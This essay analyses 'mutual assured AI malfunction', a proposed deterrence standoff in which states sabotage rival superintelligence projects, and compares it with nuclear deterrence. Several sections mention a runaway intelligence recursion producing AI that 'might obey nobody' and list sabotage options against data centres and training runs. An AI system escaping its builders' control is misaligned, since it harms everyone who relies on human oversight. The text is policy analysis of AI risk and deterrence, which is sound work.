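# Whether mutual assured AI malfunction already exists or must be built

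## What does it mean to say that the standoff already exists?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed standoff between great powers over advanced artificial intelligence. Each state expects that if it tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, so it has a reason not to try. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed the idea in a March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without suffering a devastating attack in return. Most of the debate since the paper appeared has been about the United States and China.

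Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to maintain this standoff, and they also wrote that it already exists. Their claim is hard to judge because they described the present situation in several ways that are not equivalent.

### Superintelligence and the machines behind it

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Some writers call it artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

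Developers make their leading AI models in training runs. Thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months, processing enormous amounts of data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The chips fill large data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off a great deal of heat, so rivals can find and attack them. The finished weights are only files, which an intruder can steal by copying them.

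*Superintelligence Strategy* presents an intelligence recursion as the most worrying use of such a data centre. This is fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design the next generation of AI, which then takes over the research. At present, human researchers do this work with AI help. Hendrycks has described an intelligence recursion as a fleet of thousands of AIs, and he offers it as an example of a red line, meaning an act that a state says, or lets others understand, will trigger its response. It appeals to developers because it would be fast. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one because AI systems can help to make smarter AI systems.

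### The argument for sabotage

The case for MAIM has four steps. The first is that rivals would see a project that could give one state a decisive lead in AI as a threat to their existence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) imagine a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers. It might develop missile defences good enough to stop a nuclear counterattack, or cyberweapons that could cripple a whole country. They think any particular weapon matters less than how fast the state could produce the next one. Promises of restraint would not help; Russia, they write, would take no comfort from American assurances that the United States would use its superintelligence peacefully.

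Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy are not sure that a lead would ever grow so large. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), they argue that capabilities may keep rising gradually, with China never far behind. They add that China might steal the leading model's weights, and that a nuclear power could probably protect enough of its arsenal to strike back however AI developed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. This is plausible, but it makes the threat depend on an event that may not happen.

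The next step in the argument is loss of control. People would supervise very little of the work during a recursion, and the resulting AI might obey nobody, which would endanger the builder's allies as much as its enemies. So even a government that trusts its rival's intentions may still doubt its rival's competence, and either worry is enough to make it want the project stopped.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that AI projects are easy to sabotage, because data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down in the race it was trying to win.

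*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, calls anything meant to disable a rival's AI project a maiming attack. It arranges the options on an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses from mild to severe. The ladder begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. Next come open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, adds the assassination of leading researchers and nuclear detonations high over the United States to destroy electronics.

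*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons for having an escalation ladder. The ladder gives the other side a chance to back down before matters get worse. It also suits an attacker who has to try the milder methods to find out whether they work.

Most maiming attacks serve deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. There is little point in paying for a superintelligence project that someone will wreck. Broader hostilities, at the top of the ladder, serve deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the failure of the act. MIRI notes that strategists often regard denial as more stable, provided that the defender can make the act fail.

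The last step of the argument is that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance, since they have both a strong motive and the means. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that states seeking an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". Such sabotage is a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous capability, whereas nuclear deterrence rests on the threat to retaliate after an attack.

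That conclusion requires two inferences, from what rivals could do to what they would do, and from what they would do to what the would-be monopolist expects. Only the expectation can deter anyone, because a government that has never considered the possibility of sabotage will press ahead, however exposed its data centres are.

### Six statements about the present

The 2025 paper contains at least six statements about how far the standoff has come.

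| Wording in the paper | What it claims | What would count against it today |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM "already describes" the strategic picture | The standoff exists now | A power that presses on towards superintelligence without any thought of sabotage |
| States are "already approaching" a dynamic like MAD | The standoff is near but not yet here | Trends that make sabotage harder or less likely |
| Mutual vulnerability "looms" | Each side will soon be able to cripple the other's projects | Projects that rivals cannot find, or that survive attack |
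| Deterrence "could emerge" | A standoff is possible | Almost nothing |
| MAIM is the "default" | Rivals will stop bids for dominance unless someone changes the course of events | A bid for dominance that rivals notice and leave alone |
| MAIM describes the present once it is common knowledge | The standoff exists on one condition | Nothing, for as long as governments do not share the belief |

The claims in the top and fourth rows differ greatly. Someone who denies that the standoff exists may still accept that it could emerge, and a defender can retreat from the bold wording to the modest one without appearing to concede anything.

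The word "default" is also ambiguous. It might mean that rivals would sabotage a serious bid for dominance, or that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone from making one. These predictions would look quite different to an observer, because if rivals have to keep sabotaging bids, deterrence has failed.

Common knowledge is the most demanding condition in the table. A fact is common knowledge when each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Here it would mean that Washington believes Beijing would sabotage an American bid for superintelligence, that Beijing knows Washington believes this, and vice versa. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that this condition plainly did not hold. They wrote that states were not yet operating on MAIM principles and that a paper might not be enough to change that. If they were right, the claim that the standoff already exists fails a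 condition set by its own proponents, at least for that year.

A small change in the paper's wording bears on the same problem. Hendrycks announced the paper in a post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (March 2025), which reproduces the executive summary as first released. In that summary, states that want to survive "may preventively sabotage" competing AI projects, while in the later version they "may threaten to sabotage" them. The change replaces a forecast of attacks with a forecast of threats, which is much closer to deterrence, since a rival cannot adjust its plans to an attack that nobody has led it to expect. Both versions use "may", and neither reports that any state has made such a threat.

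*Superintelligence Strategy* defines MAIM in its abstract as a deterrence regime, then infers from the relative ease of sabotaging an AI project that MAIM already describes the situation. How easy sabotage is depends on data centres, networks and weapons. A deterrence regime also needs governments that have noticed that sabotage is easy and act on it, and the abstract offers no evidence of either.

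### Description or recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether the paper was describing how the world will work or recommending how it should work, and they complained that it obscured the difference. Later writers have kept returning to this complaint. Wildeford and Delaney examined MAIM only as a description, and doubted that it was accurate.

A reader who commented beneath Hendrycks's announcement had the same impression. The reader liked much of the paper but was unhappy that it seemed to present what its authors wanted as inevitable, as if to produce a self-fulfilling prophecy. Varun Krovi, a supporter who runs the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's advocacy arm, did not treat the paper as a neutral report either. He called it "a call to action" and denied that it was a theoretical exercise.

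Describing a standoff is hard to separate from helping to create one, because deterrence consists largely of beliefs. An influential paper that describes governments as being in a standoff might help to put them in one. An author who hopes for that result has some excuse for writing in the present tense, but that does not make the claim true when it is written. A reader who wants to know whether the standoff already exists therefore has good reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

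The fullest answer to the complaint is a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article. Its writer concedes that the paper could have been clearer on this point and separates two claims. The descriptive claim is that states are fully able to watch and cripple any rival AI project that needs a vast concentration of computing power, and that they have an incentive to do so when a rival is pulling far ahead or seems likely to lose control of its AI. The normative claim is that states should preserve this vulnerability as circumstances change, for instance if training comes to need less concentrated computing power or developers move into hardened sites that are difficult to spy on. States could do some of this alone, for example by threatening to attack a rival's large underground data centre while it is still being built. Other measures would need both sides to agree.

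This position is narrower than the one in the abstract and much easier to defend. The descriptive half covers states' ability and incentive to attack, but it does not include a claim that any government has threatened an attack or held back from one. Even the incentive is conditional, since the writer accepts that neither the United States nor China would have much reason to attack if the gap between them were sure to stay small throughout. The normative half implies that the vulnerability may not last. According to the writer, a determined state could undermine it by dispersing its chips, hiding its progress, or threatening all-out retaliation for any maiming attack. The writer thinks these problems hardly arose under the conditions of the time, when security was poor and there were few leading data centres, but that states would eventually have to deal with them.

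In March 2025 Hendrycks had described MAIM as the default, but by September he was using the terms differently. Hendrycks and Khoja write of converting "the default regime of unstructured preemption" into a more stable form of deterrence. Under that default, each power may strike at a rival's project whenever it becomes frightened enough, without agreed limits or warnings. MAIM now mostly refers to the more stable arrangement that states could create through measures such as inspections and clearer red lines, although their essay also allows for minimal forms of MAIM that need no new treaty.

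Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change. They argue that someone in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd, and that norms caught up once the weapons existed. They may be right, but if governments do not yet regard a rival's project as a grave provocation, they are unlikely to be threatening war over it, and their rivals have little reason to expect them to. The essay's firmest claim about current conditions is that AI development is "currently vulnerable to state sabotage", which is again a claim about capability.

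Delaney later put the two readings into separate conclusions and judged that the original paper had defended both. In his descriptive version, China's threats or attacks prevent the United States from developing superintelligence alone. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States gets there alone. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that it would respond with attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to roughly 25%. The figures are his own judgement, and people who commented on his review would have set some of them much higher or lower. Delaney is estimating whether something will happen, which would be odd if it were already under way.

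His normative conclusion, that a MAIM standoff is the safest likely path to superintelligence, is independent of whether the standoff already exists. Someone could be certain that China would attack American data centres and still think it a disaster. Delaney shows that the same facts lead to opposite policies depending on the goal. Someone who wants the standoff would leave AI projects somewhat exposed to foreign spies and saboteurs, while someone who wants the United States to win the race would harden them and promise severe retaliation.

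### Vulnerability, deterrence and regime

Three terms keep these claims apart from here on.

Mutual vulnerability means that each side could seriously damage the other's AI projects, whether or not either threatens to. It depends on what spies can find out, what malicious code can break and what missiles can reach. Two governments could be mutually vulnerable without ever having considered superintelligence.

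Deterrence works when a state holds back because it expects a rival to act if it does not. A state can be vulnerable without being deterred. MIRI describes tabletop exercises in which players act as governments in an AI race. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, but both continued more slowly. Abecassis admits that the sample is small, and a game is weak evidence about real governments, but the exercises show how two sides can know they are vulnerable and still not be deterred. Conversely, a state that believed a bluff would hold back from a project its rival could not stop.

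A deterrence regime is working deterrence plus a shared understanding of what triggers a response and what the response will be. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without much precision on either point. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has taken down the American power grid. If fear of that response is the reason, deterrence is working there with only a vague regime. Taiwan is somewhat closer to a full regime. The United States does not say exactly what it would do, but MIRI notes that both sides can recognise the implicit trigger, a large-scale Chinese attack on the island.

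By these definitions, the abstract of the 2025 paper claims that a deterrence regime exists and supports the claim with an argument for mutual vulnerability. The reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article argues for mutual vulnerability and for a motive that would become strong under certain conditions. Unstructured preemption falls between mutual vulnerability and a deterrence regime. It could work as deterrence if a state considering a bid for dominance foresaw the attack and gave up the bid. If the state did not foresee the attack, it would just be attacked.

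Each level needs its own kind of evidence, and working deterrence is the hardest to observe. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody saw threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress in 2025. Deterrence may have worked so well that no state dared to make a bid that would warrant sabotage. Governments may not yet have taken the danger seriously enough to make threats. Sabotage might also have happened in secret. The lack of visible threats or sabotage is consistent with all three explanations. Better evidence would be a government or company that slowed, moved or abandoned a project because it feared what a rival state would do.

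## What conditions must hold before threats of sabotage deter anyone?

Vulnerability to sabotage deters a state only if it expects a rival to notice its AI project and do enough damage to make the project not worth pursuing. Military theorists have long studied when states form such expectations, and critics of MAIM have applied that work to AI. The conditions depend partly on whether the rival threatens to stop the project or to punish the state behind it.

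### Denial and punishment

Troops stationed in an invader's path deter by denial, while bombers aimed at the invader's cities deter by punishment. The RAND report *Deterring Russia and Iran* applies this distinction to American forces abroad, treating the ability to reinforce quickly as a signal of denial and extra strike forces as a signal of punishment.

*Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) treats the choice between denial and punishment as a problem of dividing military resources. A defender can use its resources to raise its chance of defeating the aggression (denial) or to increase the harm to the aggressor by damaging civilian life (punishment).

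Sabotage is a form of denial, even though it is an attack, because a rival that expects its training run to be wrecked expects its project to fail. Borghard and Lonergan (2023), in *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace*, similarly argue that better defences alone are too narrow an approach and that denial should centre on operations against hostile cyber forces.

Denial has some practical advantages over punishment. A state that relies on punishment must identify the offender and make clear in advance what it will punish. *Beyond deterrence*, a work on military strategy, argues that denial depends less on either. It adds that a state can use exercises to show that it can block an attack, whereas a willingness to punish is harder to convey. The second advantage carries over poorly to hacking, because a rival that saw a public demonstration would know which weakness to repair.

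### Seven conditions

In an essay for MIRI in April 2025, David Abecassis compiled a checklist from earlier work on deterrence, including a study by Michael Mazarr of RAND. A threat should deter if:

1. the target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the state making the threat can monitor the line;
3. it can communicate the line clearly;
4. its ability to carry out the threat is credible;
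5. its will to do so is credible;
6. the threatened cost outweighs the potential net gain;
7. the target responds to costs and benefits.

Under MAIM, the United States and China would each threaten sabotage to deter the other from an AI project that could upset the balance of power. The proposed red line is an intelligence recursion.

A state might not have to cross that line to gain a dangerous lead. Hendrycks and Khoja call a recursion the most plausible path to AI dominance, which allows for other paths. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training run by tuning it further or connecting it to software that lets it carry out long tasks. MIRI points out that developers cannot fully predict the results, so a state might acquire an alarming capability while people still ran its research.

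Abecassis worries more about a state that crosses the line, because it would then be close to dominance. The AI systems that write ordinary software could move on to AI research, and the systems they produced might soon design a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. A rival that waited for the recursion to begin would have almost no time left to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt the recursion. If the line still proved too close to the danger, they say, inspections could help states enforce earlier lines. Nobody has observed a recursion, so both sides rely on forecasts. Even several months could be tight for a government that had to discover the project, convince itself of the danger and agree on an attack.

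Monitoring is a separate problem for MAIM, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that *Superintelligence Strategy* underrates it. MIRI adds that the argument for inspections is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but a threat is credible only if the state making it can tell when its line has been crossed. A state that needs inspections to tell this cannot use the threat to obtain them. One way out, according to Abecassis, is to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, though he calls this seemingly unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. The circularity is less of a problem if ordinary espionage reveals enough to support a first, rough threat.

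The threatening state must also be able to explain the line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the example of training a model that reaches some advanced level of skill in cyberattacks. A government could easily announce this rule, but a developer would find it hard to obey. As MIRI notes, developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A company might cross the line by accident and find out only when it tested the finished model.

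### Can a vague line deter?

The longest argument about MAIM's red lines concerns salami slicing, which means advancing in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. China has created this problem around Taiwan and Russia around Ukraine, and it may be worse for AI. Wildeford and Delaney observe that AI development has no equivalent of an unmistakable nuclear strike. Delaney later described how the United States might exploit this by slowly adding computing power and enlarging its training runs, so that China never saw a sudden change.

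A recursion requires fully autonomous research, but this boundary is less sharp than it sounds because AI's help to researchers increases smoothly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress have arguably arrived, given how important coding agents have become in AI engineering. A laboratory could also stay on the permitted side of the definition by having a few people approve each experiment, while still gaining most of the speed.

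Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields long before others. He concludes that states would have no obvious threshold at which to attack. If he is right about the pace, they may also have less reason to attack, because no single step would give one state absolute dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise line. They cite the vague American threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, and they argue that undefined words such as "reasonable" constrain people effectively in law, while tax law, which avoids such words, is especially fragile. Delaney adds that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

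This defence has limits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to attack on the arrival of "AGI" would be too empty to shape anyone's expectations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) In a study of Russia and Iran, RAND advised the United States to stop using the phrase "malign influence" because a tailored deterrence strategy needs a more exact definition of the acts it is meant to prevent.

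The examples of successful ambiguity also involve events that everybody can see, such as an aircraft crossing a border or a power grid failing. The only uncertainty is whether the event was serious enough to provoke a response. A recursion that proceeds through gradual automation inside a company may produce no such event. A vague line could still make a nervous government more cautious about its own projects, but it gives the opposing government much less help in deciding when to attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made this point in an early RAND critique, from which Mazarr quotes. They feared that each side would study the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity and misread it, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

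Governments could reduce the uncertainty by talking. Hendrycks and Khoja favour ongoing talks in which states explain how they would respond to particular developments. If talks failed, they say, a rival would learn from the early steps on the escalation ladder that it had gone too far. Delaney likewise expects China to start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage. Such attacks work as warnings only if the victim understands the message. A training run that fails for no apparent reason looks like an engineering problem, so a saboteur who wants to send a warning has to give up some secrecy.

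MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A rival can observe a factory more easily than the degree of autonomy in a research programme, and would have years to react. But states would then have to give up advanced AI development altogether, including much that was harmless or useful. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could avoid escalation and still enjoy the benefits of safe AI. Abecassis doubts this, because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too.

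### Ability and will

The strength of a threat of denial depends on how well the attack would work. MIRI expects sabotage to slow AI projects without stopping them. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, and if someone corrupts the run, they can return to a version saved before the damage. Abecassis thinks the threat of denial is much weaker unless the attack would make failure almost certain.

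The target can also weaken the threat by making its AI projects harder to sabotage. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, security at AI projects would have to fall within a narrow range, good enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, yet poor enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry more resilient, which would lower the chance that an attack could end an American project if the plan succeeded. Mueller is also one of the RAND critics of MAIM.

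Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to MAIM. But if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and they regard that situation as dangerously unstable.

A rival is least likely to believe that a government will carry out the attacks most capable of stopping an AI project. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity, though they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. A covert cyberattack carries less risk, so a rival may readily believe it will happen but doubt that it will end the project. An escalation ladder partly solves this problem, because a government that has carried out milder attacks gives its rival more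 reason to expect severe ones.

### A worked example

The remaining conditions concern the target's choice. An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how strong the threat may have to be. Suppose a state races for superintelligence whenever

(1 − ps)G − pL − K > 0.

Here p is the chance that the rival acts, and s is the chance that its attack stops the project for good. G is the gain from success, L is any extra punishment that comes with the attack, and K is the cost of the project. The state neither gains nor loses anything if it holds back. Let G be 100 and K be 10.

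| Threat | p | s | L | Value of racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.3 | 20 | 80 | Race |
| Likely but mild sabotage | 0.9 | 0.3 | 20 | 45 | Race |
| Unlikely but crippling strike | 0.2 | 0.9 | 20 | 68 | Race |
| Strong, with punishment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20 | −9 | Hold back |
| Strong, without punishment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | Race |

Under the weak threat, the chance that an attack ends the project is only 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The expected gain is therefore 94, which leaves 80 after subtracting 4 for expected punishment and 10 for the cost of the project. Under the strong threat, the chance rises to 81%. The expected gain falls to 19, which is less than the expected punishment of 18 plus the project's cost of 10. Without the punishment, racing is worthwhile again, even though the project will probably fail.

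With these numbers, denial alone deters only if ps is above 0.9. Even if a rival were certain to attack, its attack would have to work more than nine times in ten. Mild sabotage can also deter, but only when combined with heavy punishment. If p is 0.9 and s is 0.3, the punishment L would have to exceed 70.

Larger stakes make deterrence harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the prize as lasting global dominance, so a G of 100 may be far too small relative to the cost of the project. If G is 1,000, even the strong threat needs a punishment above 200 to deter. MIRI makes a similar, non-numerical argument that if sabotage can only delay a project, MAIM will probably have to rely on broader punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

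Deterrence also needs a target that responds to expected gains and losses, and real leaders may not respond as the formula assumes. The formula treats a 19% chance of winning 100 as equal to a certain 19. Abecassis notes that states are often averse to risk, which counts in MAIM's favour, because a government might refuse a gamble that looked good on average if it would probably lose a huge investment. But he also lists ambition, domestic pressure and fear of an approaching crisis, any of which could make leaders reckless. Private companies also drive AI development, and a government might let them continue because it feared that intervening would ruin its chance of winning.

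### When stopping costs as much as being attacked

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote and respond to. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked. Since the two outcomes are about equally bad for the state, even a credible threat might not persuade it to stop.

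In the example, a state that races and fails ends up at −10 if there is no extra punishment, while a state that holds back ends up at zero. Racing therefore risks only the cost of the project. If the state has already spent that money, it risks nothing by continuing, and any chance that the project will survive sabotage makes continuing worthwhile.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply in part that a threat tied to a recursion leaves a state free to pursue AI by less dangerous methods. If that is possible, the state loses much less by stopping than by being attacked. Suppose that ordinary AI development has a net value of 15 to the state, and that an attack on a recursion would destroy this work too. The state then holds back, because 15 is more than the 9 it can expect from racing under a strong threat without punishment. This answers the RAND objection if the red line leaves room for valuable work.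 But if AI abilities advance together, as MIRI maintains, the line may have to forbid much of the work that would make restraint attractive.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat would be useful against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. Its refusal to negotiate or accept inspections would reveal its intentions to everyone else. In any case, they doubt that a state would keep racing if it expected such a robust response.

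These would be real benefits, but a state that races more slowly and protects its project better has not been deterred, and the protection may be a good investment. For example, if protection doubled the project's cost to 20 and cut s from 0.9 to 0.6, the value of racing under the strong threat with punishment would rise from −9 to 8.

### Fear that the rival will race anyway

The formula's most serious omission is that a state that holds back may fear that its rival will go ahead and win. Suppose the rival has an even chance of winning whenever the state holds back or fails, and that the state would lose 100 if dominated. Success would then bring the original gain of 100 and avoid an expected loss of 50. Under the strong threat with punishment, the value of racing compared with holding back rises from −9 to 0.5. It rises to 10 if the state is certain that its rival will otherwise win.

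*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a related result with a formal model that compares a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI. In the nuclear case, a first strike has probability π of disarming the enemy, which brings a gain of V. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage D, and it pays a cost I either way. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

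The more destructive a war would be, the larger the prize must be to justify striking first. As π approaches zero, meaning the enemy can almost certainly retaliate, the required prize grows without limit. In the AGI race, the harm from disaster, D, disappears from the threshold because waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe. Fear of disaster therefore gives neither player a reason to hold back. This result depends on the assumption that nobody can credibly threaten a second strike in an AGI race. MAIM's advocates hope that sabotage can instead penalize only the state that races.

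For deterrence to work, each side needs some assurance that the other is slowing down too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this mutual slowing as one of the main attractions of deterrence, since a state that slows down knows that its rival is doing the same. Delaney adds that this depends on verification, because if neither side can tell whether the other is complying, both will feel pressure to break out first.

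### What a threat of prevention needs

Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and asked whether each applied to AI. Because MAIM relies on the threat of prevention rather than retaliation, some of these features matter less than they first appear to.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Does AI sabotage have it, in Wildeford and Delaney's view? | Does a threat of prevention need it? |
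|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | No | Yes, though perhaps a less precise one |
| Visible warning of an attack | No | Yes: the saboteur must see the project in time |
| Knowledge of who attacked | No | No, unless the sabotage is also a warning |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Unclear | No: the saboteur moves first |
| A response that is very likely to succeed | Unclear | Yes |
| Little risk of losing control of the weapons | Unclear | No: fear of losing control of AI is a motive for sabotage |
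| Mutual understanding of the situation | No | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that objections about attribution and retaliation judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which did not wait for Iran to attack first. A project that is likely to fail is a poor investment whether or not its owner learns who sabotaged it. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney's article also thought they had partly misread the proposal. They had worried about untraceable attacks carried out by AI, whereas MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, and a missile strike on a data centre is easy to trace.

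These replies answer the objections about attribution and surviving a first strike, but not those about the red line, early warning, the success of the attack or mutual understanding. The unanswered objections, except the one about mutual understanding, also appear in some form on Abecassis's list. He drew that list from general deterrence theory, so defenders cannot dismiss those objections as products of a bad nuclear analogy.

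A saboteur has to act while its weapons still work against the rival's AI project. A nuclear power whose submarines are safe can wait, because it will still be able to retaliate after an attack. Mazarr argues that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could block the attack, and so would hold a kind of veto over its rival's strategy. The rival would have to strike before then, without knowing exactly how much time it had left.

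## How did nuclear mutual vulnerability come about, and is it the right precedent?

The United States and the Soviet Union became mutually vulnerable roughly fifteen years after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and their leaders took much longer to accept this. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, draws on this history and states that for MAIM "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation". If the nuclear standoff restrained leaders before they recognised it, an AI standoff might do the same.

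### How the vulnerability became mutual

*Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne 2017), a dissertation on how nuclear rivals perceived their situation, calls two states mutually vulnerable when neither can count on disarming the other under likely conditions of conflict. This requires more than the ability to hurt each other. Each state needs a second-strike capability, meaning that it could devastate an attacker with the weapons that survived a surprise attack.

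At first, the Soviet Union had only a limited ability to strike the United States. When Harry Truman left office in 1953, it had built about 120 nuclear weapons and the United States almost 1,200. Only about 50 Soviet bombers could reach the continental United States, and they could not have flown home. By 1957 Soviet crews could refuel in flight, and late that year Soviet engineers used their new missile technology to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but the country had only about 30 intercontinental missiles by mid-1962, and crews needed around ten hours to prepare them for launch.

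By 1964 the Soviet Union had nearly 500 intercontinental missiles and bombers, and American commanders had little chance of destroying enough of them in a first strike. Milne concludes that the technical basis for a lasting stalemate existed by the early-to-mid 1960s. In *Variable MADness* (2025), an essay on nuclear strategy, Austin Long dates it to the mid-to-late 1960s.

American officials could follow the change through secret studies of hypothetical wars, which the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small group under the National Security Council, prepared each year. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) includes declassified summaries, which the table combines with figures from Milne.

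| Study | Expected American losses | Who would come out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 1952 | 22–35 million dead | Any superiority would be short-lived |
| Subcommittee, 1958 | 50 million dead | The United States |
| Subcommittee, 1961 | 68–83 million dead | The Soviet Union in two scenarios, the United States in one |
| Subcommittee, 1962 | 47–93 million dead | The United States |
| Subcommittee, 1963 | Over 100 million casualties | Neither, whoever struck first |

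After the 1963 briefing, President John F. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate". The American war plan still kept an option to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack.

### How much destruction was enough?

Despite the stalemate, Washington still had to decide how many weapons to buy. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, based his answer on "assured destruction", the ability to devastate the Soviet Union even after absorbing an attack. A Pentagon paper of August 1963 already used the idea to justify a force of 1,200 Minuteman missiles, according to a commentary published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Pentagon thought a larger force would add little usable military power.

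McNamara (1964) developed the argument in a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation*. He calls assured destruction a "vital first objective" in the National Security Archive's copy and admits that nobody can say precisely how much destruction would be enough, but suggests a level that includes killing 55 million people. Two of his former officials later gave the standard as 20–25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes them describing it as a judgement that McNamara reached and that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. Soviet missiles had made the United States vulnerable regardless of what McNamara thought, but he chose what level of retaliation to treat as sufficient.

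Missile defences threatened mutual vulnerability, because a country might consider striking first if it could shoot down the missiles its enemy had left. The Soviet Union had begun to install defences around Moscow by the end of 1966, and the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum to the president, cited this as one reason to decide whether the United States should build its own. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended areas and left most of their people exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues see the treaty as a deliberate effort to preserve mutual vulnerability, and they want similar understandings against fortifying AI data centres.

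### Leaders who did not accept it

Milne found no steady agreement in either capital that the vulnerability would last. In 1961 Paul Nitze, an assistant defense secretary, argued that the United States could "in some real sense be victorious" in a nuclear war over Berlin. McNamara disagreed, and later told him that a better relative position meant nothing when each side could destroy the other's civilisation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were closer to Nitze's view. Two decades later, Ronald Reagan's administration largely dismissed the idea that the vulnerability was permanent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* recounts that Donald Brennan, the strategist who popularised the acronym MAD, also wanted policymakers to look for a way out.

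Soviet leaders took longer to accept mutual vulnerability. According to their ideology, socialism would defeat capitalism, even in a nuclear war. When Georgy Malenkov, who briefly led the government after Stalin's death, spoke publicly about how destructive such a war would be, his colleagues made him recant. Soviet analysts did not model the effects of a nuclear exchange until the late 1960s. In 1968 the director of a missile-industry institute told a Defence Ministry council that the Soviet Union could not win, whether it struck first or second.

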